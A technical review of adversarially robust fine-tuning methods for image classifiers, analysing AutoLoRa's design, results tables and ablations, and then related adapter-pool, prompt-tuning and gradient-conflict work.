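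On CIFAR-100, a randomly initialized head has an accuracy of about 1%, so $s$ starts at about 0.01. The program updates $s$ only once per epoch, so the pretrained weights hardly move during the first epoch while the head and the branch adapt to the new classes. This probably helps, because a random head sends uninformative gradients into the extractor and could damage the robust features from pretraining before the head has learned anything. A gentler start to robust fine-tuning helped a lot in Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments with standard pretrained models. But a warm-up doesn't require a separate branch, and neither baseline in the AutoLoRa experiments has this kind of warm-up.

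### The learning-rate rule

A second scheduler controls the learning rate. Xu and colleagues set aside 5% of the training images for validation and measure robust accuracy on them under PGD-10. The learning rate starts at 0.01. In their 60-epoch example, the scheduler checks every four epochs whether to halve the rate, and after each halving it restores the weights with the best robust validation accuracy so far. Training ends early if the rate falls below 0.00001.

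Either of two conditions triggers a halving. One is that neither the learning rate nor the best validation accuracy has changed since the last check. The other, as printed, is

$$\sum_{e=c_{j-1}}^{c_j-1}\mathbf{1}\left[R_{e+1}<R_e\right]\le 0.75\,(c_j-c_{j-1}),$$

where $R_e$ is the robust validation accuracy at epoch $e$, and $c_{j-1}$ and $c_j$ are the epochs of two consecutive checks. The sum counts the epochs in which accuracy fell. With four epochs between checks, the condition holds whenever accuracy fell in three or fewer of them. The program would halve the rate after four epochs of steady improvement and leave it alone after four epochs of decline.

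This is almost certainly a mistake in the formula, which is the same in both versions of the paper. The accompanying text describes halving the rate when accuracy has not increased for most of the interval. AutoAttack's step-size rule, on which Xu and colleagues modeled theirs, counts the steps that raised the loss and halves the step size when there were too few. The equivalent here would be to count the epochs in which accuracy rose and halve the rate if they made up less than 75% of the interval.

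The plots also suggest that the experiments did not use the condition as printed. Following it literally would halve the learning rate at nearly every check. Ten halvings would bring a rate of 0.01 below the stopping threshold, so training would end after about 40 epochs, but the plots for AutoLoRa extend to 60. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should correct the inequality first.

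Validation accuracy can also be noisy on small datasets. The bird dataset below has 5,994 training images, so about 300 are available for validation, and a single image changes the accuracy by a third of a percentage point.

### Results on six datasets

Xu and colleagues started with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 pretrained adversarially on ImageNet at 4/255. They fine-tuned and tested them at 8/255 on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, textures, 120 dog breeds, 200 bird species and Caltech256. The baselines are TRADES fine-tuning and the TRADES version of TWINS. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

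| Network | Dataset | TRADES fine-tuning | TWINS | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 81.51% / 47.52% | 85.27% / 47.89% | 84.20% / 48.95% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 58.55% / 24.07% | 63.03% / 25.45% | 62.10% / 27.48% |
| ResNet-18 | Textures | 47.86% / 20.37% | 49.07% / 20.87% | 48.72% / 21.91% |
| ResNet-18 | Dogs | 47.23% / 8.14% | 48.73% / 9.35% | 48.57% / 10.75% |
| ResNet-18 | Birds | 47.88% / 15.66% | 51.62% / 15.95% | 51.00% / 16.62% |
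| ResNet-18 | Caltech256 | 61.85% / 38.17% | 65.22% / 38.23% | 64.16% / 39.00% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 86.33% / 51.67% | 86.50% / 51.73% | 86.93% / 52.00% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 63.25% / 28.26% | 65.52% / 28.37% | 66.20% / 29.50% |
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 52.99% / 23.35% | 54.22% / 23.88% | 53.35% / 25.59% |
| ResNet-50 | Dogs | 62.68% / 12.73% | 63.64% / 14.41% | 62.33% / 17.44% |
| ResNet-50 | Birds | 57.27% / 23.09% | 63.58% / 23.71% | 62.78% / 24.40% |
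| ResNet-50 | Caltech256 | 66.78% / 42.17% | 69.41% / 42.27% | 69.85% / 42.63% |

AutoLoRa has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in every row. Its lead over TWINS ranges from 0.27 to 3.03 points and averages about 1.2. Its clean accuracy is lower than that of TWINS in nine of the twelve rows, by up to 1.31 points, and about half a point lower on average.

Some of the gain in robustness could therefore come from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. A larger weight on the KL term in TRADES also raises robustness at the expense of clean accuracy, and Xu and colleagues do not test TWINS with different weights. A different balance can't explain the ResNet-50 results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech256, where AutoLoRa is better on both measures, although two of the three gains in robustness are under half a point.

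AutoLoRa's advantage over ordinary TRADES fine-tuning is clearer. It is more robust in all twelve rows and has higher clean accuracy in eleven. The exception is dogs with ResNet-50, where the paper reports a clean gain of 0.15 points but its numbers give a loss of 0.35.

The dog results also show why the choice of attack matters. With ResNet-50, AutoLoRa's lead over TWINS is 3.03 points under AutoAttack, the largest in the table, but 0.34 under PGD-10. Accuracy is 12 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10 for TRADES fine-tuning, almost 11 points lower for TWINS and about 8 points lower for AutoLoRa. PGD-10 therefore overestimates the robustness of all three networks, with the smallest overestimate for AutoLoRa.

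Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned four pretrained vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Compared with TRADES fine-tuning, AutoLoRa raised clean accuracy by 0.60 to 0.92 points and accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.45 to 0.80 points. The paper does not give AutoAttack results for these networks, and gains this small under PGD-10 are weak evidence.

#### How reliable the differences are

Xu and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and compared the methods with t-tests. All twelve gains over TWINS under AutoAttack have p-values below 0.05, so they are unlikely to be due to the random seed alone. Four of the nine losses in clean accuracy are also significant.

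One of these tests is hard to interpret. On Caltech256 with ResNet-50, AutoLoRa leads TWINS under PGD-10 by 0.03 points, which is about one image in a test set of 3,549, yet the p-value is 0.0413. Either the results varied by only about an image between runs, or the table doesn't show averages over the seeds. The paper reports no standard deviations that could show which is true.

The choice of checkpoint is a more serious problem. For every method, Xu and colleagues report results from the epoch with the best PGD-10 accuracy on the test images. This inflates all the results somewhat, and it favors methods whose accuracy varies more between epochs, because they are more likely to reach a high value by chance. It also hides any decline late in training. AutoLoRa already measures robust accuracy on validation images, so Xu and colleagues could easily have used those to choose the epoch.

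The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage on ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues took the baselines' settings from the grid search for TWINS, but Liu and colleagues evaluated TWINS only on ResNet-50. A method that is sensitive to its settings could well need different ones for a smaller network. However, AutoLoRa's average lead over TWINS under AutoAttack is about the same on both networks, so any disadvantage was probably small.

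### Learning rate, rank and starting point

AutoLoRa's clearest practical benefit is that it is much less sensitive to the learning rate. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with three initial learning rates, using the fixed schedule from the TWINS experiments instead of AutoLoRa's own learning-rate rule. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.03 |
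|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES fine-tuning | 24.07% | 20.96% | 18.29% |
| TWINS | 23.51% | 25.45% | 1.00% |
| AutoLoRa, fixed schedule | 27.51% | 27.21% | 27.33% |

TWINS ends at chance accuracy with the highest learning rate, while AutoLoRa's accuracy hardly changes. With its automatic rule, AutoLoRa reached 27.48%, no better than with the fixed schedule, so the rule is not the source of its advantage. Adding the same rule to TWINS slightly lowered its accuracy under PGD-10 on all four datasets. The drop was below 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but 1.31 points on textures. The rule can replace a search for a good learning rate, but it doesn't make the network more robust than the search would.

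Xu and colleagues attribute this stability to the branch. The warm-up could also contribute, since a high learning rate does the most damage early in training, and so could the loss weights, which AutoLoRa kept in this test.

The rank of the branch matters more on some datasets than on others. These are ResNet-18 accuracies under PGD-10, with the baselines for comparison.

| Rank | Extra parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Textures | Birds |
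|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30% | 52.71% | 32.00% | 25.43% | 22.06% |
| 4 | 2.49% | 52.75% | 32.75% | 24.95% | 22.51% |
| 8 | 4.87% | 54.27% | 32.71% | 27.34% | 22.70% |
| 16 | 9.62% | 54.17% | 32.63% | 27.23% | 21.92% |
| TWINS | none | 53.04% | 30.37% | 24.87% | 21.35% |
| TRADES fine-tuning | none | 52.97% | 30.08% | 23.49% | 21.13% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that a higher rank lets the branch fit the clean images better and so give better predictions to imitate, with little gain beyond rank 8. On CIFAR-100, even rank 2 keeps most of the advantage. On CIFAR-10, ranks 2 and 4 are slightly worse than TRADES fine-tuning, and the advantage appears only between ranks 4 and 8. The branch keeps the clean gradient out of the feature extractor at any rank, so if this separation were the main benefit, the advantage should not disappear at lower ranks. The quality of the teacher may therefore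 matter more than the separation, at least on this dataset. Rank 8 was also chosen using test accuracy, which makes the main results look slightly better than they should.

How the network was pretrained has a larger effect than any of these choices. Xu and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 experiments with networks pretrained at budgets between 0 (standard pretraining) and 8/255, keeping the fine-tuning and test budget at 8/255. The table again gives accuracy under PGD-10.

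| Dataset | Method | Pretrained at 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES fine-tuning | 13.33% | 26.33% | 28.28% | 30.08% | 31.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | TWINS | 26.24% | 27.67% | 28.33% | 30.37% | 31.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoLoRa | 27.21% | 29.97% | 31.60% | 32.71% | 33.31% |
| Textures | TRADES fine-tuning | 7.23% | 23.62% | 25.32% | 23.49% | 25.48% |
| Textures | TWINS | 8.72% | 20.32% | 24.15% | 24.87% | 25.16% |
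| Textures | AutoLoRa | 9.63% | 24.41% | 26.38% | 27.34% | 27.63% |

AutoLoRa leads in every column, but on textures it reaches only 9.63% from a standard pretrained network, and pretraining with a budget of just 1/255 adds almost 15 points. The branch cannot replace robust pretraining when there are few training images. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, the two newer methods do reasonably well even from a standard network. TRADES fine-tuning does much worse there, perhaps because its learning rate, chosen for a robust starting point, was ten times lower than that of TWINS.

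### The missing comparison

AutoLoRa differs from TRADES fine-tuning by adding the low-rank branch, a classification loss on adversarial images, loss weights that follow the branch's accuracy, and the learning-rate rule. The experiments test only the learning-rate rule separately from the other changes.

Removing $BA$ while keeping everything else, including the KL term and the changing loss weights, would isolate the branch's effect. Clean images would then pass through the same weights as adversarial ones. If the clean loss were allowed to update $W$, the experiment would test whether keeping that loss out of the feature extractor helps. If the stop-gradient on $W$ stayed in place, the clean loss would train only the head, and the experiment would test whether the branch's extra parameters produce a better teacher. Xu and colleagues report neither experiment, so their results are stronger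 evidence for the whole method than for the separate branch.

Their experiments with $\alpha$ give some indirect evidence. A small $\alpha$ quickly moves the weight to the adversarial terms, and a large one delays this. The table gives the ResNet-18 results, with one column for each value of $\alpha$.

| Accuracy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 81.97% | 83.16% | 84.12% | 84.20% | 84.17% | 85.08% | 84.57% |
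| CIFAR-10, PGD-10 | 53.07% | 54.35% | 54.06% | 54.27% | 53.06% | 52.91% | 51.92% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 60.89% | 61.51% | 61.89% | 62.10% | 62.66% | 64.80% | 61.91% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-10 | 32.68% | 33.57% | 32.92% | 32.71% | 31.39% | 31.08% | 20.21% |

Clean accuracy rises as $\alpha$ goes from 0.2 to 1.0, but robust accuracy is highest at 0.5 on both datasets, although Xu and colleagues write that both rise over this range. Delaying the adversarial terms too much is harmful, especially on CIFAR-100. With $\alpha=5$ and a branch accuracy of 60%, $s$ is only 0.08, so the feature extractor would still be learning very slowly.

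The most informative setting is $\alpha=0.2$. By the time the branch reaches 60% accuracy, the weight on the clean loss is already below 0.1 and the weight on the KL term is about 5.4, so the clean loss has little direct influence on the branch meant for it. On CIFAR-100, this network still has 32.68% accuracy under PGD-10, practically the same as with the default setting and more than two points above TWINS. On CIFAR-10 it only matches TWINS. The CIFAR-100 result suggests that much of the gain there comes from something other than a strong, separate clean loss. One candidate is imitating softened predictions, since Zhang and colleagues found that a KL term alone could prevent the collapse of a network with no separate parameters.

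### Later work

RobustSSL, a benchmark for comparing robust pretraining methods, offers AutoLoRa as one of its two fine-tuning procedures. The other is ordinary fine-tuning, for which the user must choose a learning rate and batch size for each pretrained model. AutoLoRa suits the benchmark because a fair comparison of many pretrained models needs a procedure that works without separate tuning for each. However, the paper's code is part of the benchmark's repository, so the benchmark's use of AutoLoRa is not an independent endorsement.

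*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* and *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, both from 2025, cite AutoLoRa. Wang and colleagues neither cite it nor compare against it in their 2026 work on sparse fine-tuning. They want to train as few parameters as possible, so they compare their method with full adversarial training and with LoRA variants that freeze the original weights. AutoLoRa would not qualify as parameter-efficient, but it would have been a useful reference point for the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

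Their results bear on AutoLoRa's choice to give the low-rank part to the clean loss, because the low-rank update was flexible enough for clean images but not for adversarial ones. When they fine-tuned a standard pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost identical clean accuracy, 86.26% and 86.24%. Under AutoAttack, LoRA reached 38.00% and full fine-tuning 41.38%.

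*FullLoRA* (2024), which also fine-tunes vision transformers with low-rank modules, found a similar imbalance on CIFAR-10. At rank 32, its method reached 87.12% clean accuracy and 46.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.83% and 48.26% for full fine-tuning. Both papers use a single low-rank update for clean and adversarial images, so they do not test a separate branch. But their results suggest that if one of the two losses is limited to a low-rank update, it should be the clean loss.

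Wang and colleagues also ranked the transformer's weights by the size of their gradients, once for clean images and once for adversarial ones, to find which weights each loss affects most. The top 5% from each ranking shared about 31% of their members, far more than the 5% expected by chance. Training only the 5% chosen with adversarial images gave 82.55% clean accuracy and 44.41% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 54.33% and 25.36% for the 5% chosen with clean images. AutoLoRa lets the adversarial loss update every weight in the extractor, but this result suggests that a small, well-chosen subset might be enough.

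## Several small adapters on one pretrained model

In AutoLoRa, the clean loss does not update the feature extractor, but the adversarial loss still updates all of it. A stricter design would freeze the pretrained weights and give each loss its own adapter, so that the two losses share no trainable weights. As of October 2026, no published test appears to train such a pair on one frozen vision model and compare it with a design that shares trainable weights. The closest experiments train clean and robust adapters as competing alternatives, or train several adapters with other roles.

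### Two adapters with no shared trainable weights

Let $W_0$ be the frozen weights, and let $\phi_c$ and $\phi_a$ be the clean and robust adapters, each with its own head. The combined loss is

$$\alpha\,L(W_0,\phi_c;\,x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,L(W_0,\phi_a;\,x',y).$$

The first term does not depend on $\phi_a$ and the second does not depend on $\phi_c$, so no trained weight receives both gradients and they cannot conflict. The sum is therefore two independent problems that could be solved in separate training runs, and $\alpha$ only rescales their gradients. This independence requires separate heads, because a shared head would receive both gradients, as it does in AutoLoRa.

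The drawback is that neither loss can improve the features the other uses. The clean mode of Rebuffi and colleagues' network did better than standard training, apparently because the shared weights had also learned from adversarial images. A frozen backbone can't learn from such images, so the clean adapter is exactly what ordinary LoRA fine-tuning would produce.

The backbone also has to suit both adapters. LoRA results from Hua and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues suggest that a low-rank update preserves robustness more easily than it creates it. A pair of adapters would therefore probably need a robust backbone, and the clean adapter would have to recover the clean accuracy lost in robust pretraining. It is an open question whether a low-rank update can do that.

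The design does save storage. Take ViT-B/16, with 86 million parameters, and add rank-8 updates to every linear layer in its 12 blocks. Each block has four attention matrices of 768 by 768 and two larger matrices of 768 by 3,072, so one adapter has

$$12\times\big[\,4\times 8\,(768+768)+2\times 8\,(768+3072)\,\big]=1{,}327{,}104$$

parameters. A head for 100 classes adds 76,900. The backbone with two adapters and two heads comes to about 88.8 million parameters, compared with 172 million for two full models. At four bytes per parameter, that is 355 MB instead of 688 MB.

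One pair of adapters saves at most half the parameters because the backbone takes up most of the space, but the saving grows with the number of tasks. Ten tasks with a pair each would need about 114 million parameters instead of 1.72 billion. After $BA$ is added to $W_0$, running either mode takes no more computation than running the original network.

### Clean and robust adapters as rivals

Training a clean LoRA and an adversarial LoRA on the same frozen model produces such a pair, even if the aim was to see which is better, because the two adapters never interact. Two papers from 2025 do this with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog".

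Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, add low-rank updates to all the weight matrices of CLIP's image and text encoders. Training alternates between adjusting the perturbation to raise the loss and adjusting $A$ and $B$ to lower it. They report that, on eight datasets with few labeled images per class, the adversarial LoRA resists FGSM and PGD much better than the clean one and loses little clean accuracy. If this result holds under stronger attacks, a separate clean adapter would add little.

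*DAC-LoRA* (2025) compares a clean LoRA, a LoRA trained with ordinary PGD, and its own method, which changes the attack during training. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, accuracy under PGD was 29.19% for the clean LoRA, 61.01% for the PGD-trained LoRA and 72.86% for DAC-LoRA. DAC-LoRA's clean accuracy was almost the same as the best baseline's. But a classifier with no adversarial training usually falls to nearly zero under a strong attack, so the clean LoRA's 29.19% suggests that this attack was fairly mild.

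*Elytra* (2025) comes closer to a switchable design. It freezes a vision transformer already fine-tuned for its task and trains a rank-16 LoRA, called a "security patch", to correct the model's errors on adversarial images. Removing the patch restores the original classifier exactly, so the clean mode needs no adapter. However, correcting the original model's errors is easier than resisting an attacker who targets the patched model.

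There may be better ways to make a frozen model robust than a low-rank update. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) keeps the backbone frozen and adds a component to the first transformer block that imitates the attention pattern of robust models, which depends little on the input. The paper reports that this gives better robustness than standard adversarial fine-tuning on far more data, and reduces clean accuracy much less. If this holds, a standard backbone would be more usable for a pair of clean and robust adapters than the LoRA results suggest.

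### A pool of adapters for different budgets

Some methods mix several adapters instead of switching between them. *Adapters Mixup* (Nguyen and Le, 2024) does this for text classifiers, and *Mixture of Adversarial LoRAs* (Yang, Liu and Wei, 2024) does it for images. Yang and colleagues train four adapters on one vision transformer, each with a different perturbation budget, and make a new combination of them for each task.

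In each few-shot task, the network gets one or five labeled images (support images) for each of five classes and must classify new images (query images). It averages the features of each class's support images and assigns a query to the class with the closest average, so there is no classification head to train.

#### Training the pool

Instead of starting each LoRA at zero, Yang and colleagues start from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. Each piece has a singular value, which gives its size, and a pair of singular vectors, which give its directions. They split each weight matrix into

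$$W=W_{\mathrm{res}}+BA,$$

where $BA$ holds the eight largest pieces and $W_{\mathrm{res}}$ holds the rest. (The paper writes the product as $AB$.) Training freezes only $W_{\mathrm{res}}$, so the adapter can change the largest components of the pretrained weights.

One training step for one adapter goes as follows.

1. The program samples a small task from ImageNet, and a two-step PGD attack perturbs the query images within the adapter's budget.
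2. The program moves $A$ and $B$ a small distance in the direction that raises the loss on these images.
3. It computes the gradient at this worse point and uses it to update the original $A$ and $B$.

The second step adversarially perturbs the adapter weights, which favors adapters that still work after small changes to their parameters. Yang and colleagues describe this as perturbing singular values and vectors, but that description is exact only at the start, because $A$ and $B$ generally stop being scaled singular vectors after the first update.

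The four budgets are 0.01/255, 0.1/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Every adapter trains on both clean and adversarial images with a TRADES-style loss, in which the KL term has a weight of 6. The adapters therefore differ in perturbation budget and don't separate the clean and adversarial losses. But a budget of 0.01/255 allows a change of only a hundredth of one brightness level, so the first adapter trains on practically clean images.

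#### Merging at test time

For each adapter $i$, the program computes two averages over the support images. $C_i$ is the cosine similarity between an image's features and its own class average, and $V_i$ is the similarity to the averages of the other classes. A useful adapter has a high $C_i$ and a low $V_i$, which gives the score

$$q_i=\lambda C_i-(1-\lambda)V_i.$$

The program keeps the two adapters with the highest scores and gives them weights $\zeta_i$ proportional to $e^{\beta q_i}$, which add up to 1. With $\beta=10$ and scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. The merged matrix is

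$$W'=W_{\mathrm{res}}+\sum_i \zeta_i B_iA_i.$$

Finally, the program sets the smallest singular values of $W'$ to zero. None of this needs gradient descent.

With one support image per class, each image is its own class average, so $C_i$ is 1 for every adapter and the choice depends only on $V_i$. The program therefore favors the adapters that make the five support images look least alike. In both settings, it fixes the mixture before receiving any query and uses the same one for clean and attacked queries.

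#### Few-shot results

Yang and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on Meta-Dataset, which combines ImageNet with nine other datasets, including ones of handwritten characters, fungi and traffic signs. The backbone is a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet without attacks. One baseline, PM, trains the whole network on clean few-shot tasks. The other, StyleAdv, perturbs the style of the images instead of individual pixels. The attack is PGD-10 at 4.5/255.

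| Support images per class | Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PM | 60.35% | 13.54% |
| 1 | StyleAdv | 57.58% | 14.11% |
| 1 | Adapter pool | 65.16% | 28.09% |
| 5 | PM | 78.44% | 23.51% |
| 5 | StyleAdv | 76.12% | 23.59% |
| 5 | Adapter pool | 81.70% | 45.23% |

The paper's headline gains, 12.92 points of clean accuracy and 49.72 points of robust accuracy, come from the handwritten characters. On a second benchmark of eight datasets, including chest X-rays and satellite images, clean accuracy improved over PM by an average of only 0.86 points with one support image per class and 0.50 points with five.

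Neither baseline trains against pixel attacks, so the large gains in robustness mostly show the expected benefit of adversarial training. The PGD attack is also weak. Each of its ten steps is a tenth of the budget, so a pixel starting from its original value reaches the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. For AutoAttack, Yang and colleagues switched to an adversarially pretrained backbone, on which the pool raised accuracy at 4/255 from 17.14% to 31.00%. This is better evidence of robustness, but it doesn't confirm the PGD results for the standard backbone.

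The clean gains may also be slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$, $\beta$ and the number of retained singular values separately for each dataset, using five validation tasks from that dataset.

#### Does the pool matter?

Yang and colleagues varied the pool and measured average clean accuracy on Meta-Dataset with one support image per class.

| Pool | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
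| One adapter, 3.5/255 | 58.54% |
| Four adapters, all at 3.5/255 | 62.01% |
| Four adapters, each with random budgets | 63.70% |
| Four adapters, one budget each | 65.16% |
| Six adapters, one budget each | 63.17% |

About half of the gain from using the full pool instead of one adapter comes from having four adapters, even if they differ only in their random seeds. Giving each adapter its own budget adds another three points over a common budget, but only 1.5 over random budgets. Separating the adapters by budget therefore helps, but by less than the difference between the first and fourth rows.

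Other parts of the method matter at least as much. Without the attack on the weights, the full pool averaged 62.61%. Before small singular values were removed, the chosen mixture reached 63.22%, compared with 60.97% for a plain average of the four adapters' weights, so the merging rule is useful.

These ablations measure only clean accuracy, so they do not show whether separate budgets make the network more robust. Raising the weight on the KL term from 6 to 8 clearly improved robustness, increasing accuracy under PGD-10 from 28.09% to 35.95% while lowering clean accuracy by 1.2 points. But changing that weight requires retraining the pool, whereas switching between a clean adapter and a robust one could change the balance between clean and robust accuracy without retraining.

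### Prompts that separate shortcuts from useful features

In vision-language models such as CLIP, learned prompts can replace low-rank adapters. Each prompt is a short list of learned vectors that replaces the words around a class name, such as "a photo of a", while both encoders stay frozen. *MoAPT* (2025) trains several prompts on adversarial images and uses a small router to weight them. As in the pool of LoRAs, no prompt is reserved for the clean loss.

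In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary adversarial prompt tuning (APT) makes CLIP robust on its training classes, but that its robustness on new classes declines as training continues. They attribute the decline to shortcuts, which are features that resist attacks on the training classes but are irrelevant to other classes. Their method, ADAPT, trains a target prompt for later use and two decoy prompts meant to absorb the shortcuts.

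At each step, PGD attacks the network with its target prompt. The program then picks one decoy at random and trains it to classify the attacked images while pushing its text embeddings away from those of a handwritten prompt. The target prompt trains on the same images with the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x',y)+\beta\,\|t-t_H\|_1+\lambda\cos^2\big(\bar t,\,\mathrm{sg}(\bar d)\big).$$

Here $t$ and $t_H$ are the text embeddings from the target and handwritten prompts, and $\bar t$ and $\bar d$ are the target and decoy embeddings averaged over all classes. The second term keeps the target prompt close to the handwritten one. The third pushes it towards a right angle with the decoy, with a stop-gradient so that only the target moves.

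ADAPT trains both kinds of prompt on adversarial images and uses no clean images in its classification losses. It is therefore designed to separate shortcuts from useful features, rather than a clean objective from an adversarial one. It discards the decoy prompts after training, so the final model has only one mode.

Chen and colleagues started from a CLIP model already fine-tuned for robustness. They trained on half the classes in each of 11 datasets and tested with a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

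| Method | Training classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt, no tuning | 44.51% / 14.62% | 42.16% / 16.14% |
| APT | 58.62% / 27.40% | 30.13% / 10.96% |
| ADAPT | 60.04% / 27.48% | 38.98% / 15.65% |
| ADAPT without the decoy pool | 59.95% / 27.55% | 36.43% / 14.75% |
| ADAPT without the right-angle term | 60.19% / 27.56% | 37.52% / 13.16% |
| ADAPT without the closeness term | 58.34% / 27.37% | 34.14% / 12.54% |

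ADAPT does much better than APT on new classes, but the untuned model still does slightly better than ADAPT on both measures. Most of ADAPT's benefit comes from avoiding damage from tuning. The closeness term, which doesn't involve decoys, contributes the most.

The two ablations of the decoys are hard to reconcile. The decoys affect the target prompt only through the right-angle term, so removing the decoys should give the same target prompt as removing the term, apart from chance. Yet the results on new classes differ by 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.6 of robust accuracy. Either the results vary that much between runs, or "without the pool" means something else, such as keeping a single decoy. The decoys probably help a little, but how much is hard to say.

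Chen and colleagues also designed an attack that exploits the decoys. For each image, it picks three wrong classes that the target prompt nearly confuses with the right one and that match the decoys' shortcuts. It runs PGD towards each class and keeps the most damaging result. The attack lowered robust accuracy from 27.48% to 23.62% on the training classes and from 15.65% to 13.66% on new ones.

The decoys may not be the cause of this drop. Aiming at specific wrong classes often strengthens an attack, and AutoAttack, which does this without decoys, lowered accuracy on new classes by a similar amount, from 14.41% to 12.59% over ten of the datasets. Running the new attack with three wrong classes chosen from the target prompt alone would show whether access to the decoys gives an attacker any further advantage.

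## Does separation reduce gradient conflict?

Separate adapters on a frozen backbone avoid gradient conflict altogether, but most designs still train some weights on both losses. Xu and colleagues built AutoLoRa because they measured low similarity between the clean and adversarial gradients in such weights. Whether low similarity is harmful depends on its sign and on the sizes of the two gradients.

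### When one gradient harms the other loss

Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the shared weights and $g_2$ that of the adversarial loss, including any weights placed on the losses. A plain gradient step on their sum, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the weights by $-\eta(g_1+g_2)$. For a small step, the clean loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\,g_1\cdot(g_1+g_2) = -\eta\left(\|g_1\|^2+g_1\cdot g_2\right).$$

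The clean loss rises only when $\rho$, the cosine between the two gradients, is below $-\|g_1\|/\|g_2\|$. Suppose $g_1$ has length 1 and $g_2$ has length 3. The table gives the change in each loss, as a multiple of $\eta$, for a step on both losses and for a step on the adversarial loss alone.

| Cosine | Clean loss, step on both | Adversarial loss, step on both | Clean loss, adversarial step only | Adversarial loss, adversarial step only |
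|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.6 | −9.6 | −0.6 | −9.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −9.0 | 0 | −9.0 |
| −0.2 | −0.4 | −8.4 | +0.6 | −9.0 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | −7.5 | +1.5 | −9.0 |

At a cosine of 0, the clean loss falls as fast as if the network were training on it alone. At −0.2 it falls at 40% of that rate, and at −0.5 it rises. The adversarial loss has the larger gradient, so its descent slows only slightly. The two losses cannot both rise, since their changes add up to $-\eta\|g_1+g_2\|^2$. Low similarity therefore does not by itself mean conflict, and a mildly negative cosine may matter a lot or very little, depending on the gradients' lengths.

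The approximation ignores curvature, whose effect grows with the square of the step length. In the row with a cosine of 0, a step on both losses has ten times the squared length of a step on the clean loss alone. A large adversarial gradient could therefore disturb the clean loss at a high learning rate even when it is at right angles to the clean gradient. This might partly explain why TWINS collapsed at the highest learning rate Xu and colleagues tried, but a lower rate would also fix the problem.

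The last two columns show roughly what AutoLoRa does to the feature extractor, which no longer receives the clean classification gradient. At a cosine of −0.2, the adversarial loss falls by 9.0 instead of 8.4, and the clean loss, measured in the shared weights, rises by 0.6 instead of falling by 0.4. Even with separate branches, updating the shared weights can therefore raise the clean loss, and the low-rank branch and the KL term have to compensate for that increase.

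### The measurement behind AutoLoRa

Xu and colleagues define gradient similarity for one training image as

$$\cos\big(\nabla_W L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),y),\;\nabla_W \mathrm{KL}(f(x'),f(x))\big),$$

where $W$ is the feature extractor, and they average it over all the training images. For TWINS, they first add up the gradients from its frozen and adaptive networks. They plotted the result for ordinary TRADES fine-tuning and for TWINS on textures, CIFAR-10 and birds. They call the similarity "quite low" and the directions "orthogonal and even conflicting", but the text gives no values, and the difference between orthogonal and conflicting is the one that matters.

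TRADES fine-tuning had lower gradient similarity and lower PGD-10 accuracy than TWINS. Xu and colleagues infer that diverging gradients hinder robustness, but this is a correlation between two methods that also differ in batch statistics and effective learning rate. The accuracy differences are also small. In their ResNet-18 results, TWINS leads under PGD-10 by 1.38 points on textures, 0.22 on birds and 0.07 on CIFAR-10. Even if higher similarity caused these gains, its effect was slight on the last two datasets.

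A low value is also less alarming than it sounds, because the definition compares the gradient of the clean loss with that of the KL term, which measures only how far the attack moves the prediction. The gradient of cross-entropy on adversarial images, by contrast, contains most of the clean gradient when the perturbation is small. Suppose the attack adds to the clean gradient a second component of equal length at right angles to it. The clean gradient then has a cosine of 0 with the added component but 0.71 with the full adversarial gradient, so the same network could appear to have much more gradient conflict under the first definition than under the second.

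The gradients' lengths are missing as well. The TRADES weight $\beta$ leaves the cosine unchanged but makes the adversarial gradient longer. If the two gradients have equal length before weighting and $\beta$ is 6, a small step on the combined loss raises the clean loss once the cosine falls below about −0.17. The optimizer follows gradients averaged over images, and the cosine between those averages can differ from the average of the per-image cosines. A per-image cosine also leaves out how an update computed from one image changes the loss on every other image.

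### Telling disagreement from noise

A cosine can also be low because the gradients are noisy. Suppose each measured gradient is the true gradient plus random noise with four times its squared length. Two independent measurements of the same gradient then have a cosine of about 1/(1+4) = 0.2. If the clean and adversarial gradients are both this noisy, a measured cosine of 0.1 would correspond to a true cosine of about 0.5.

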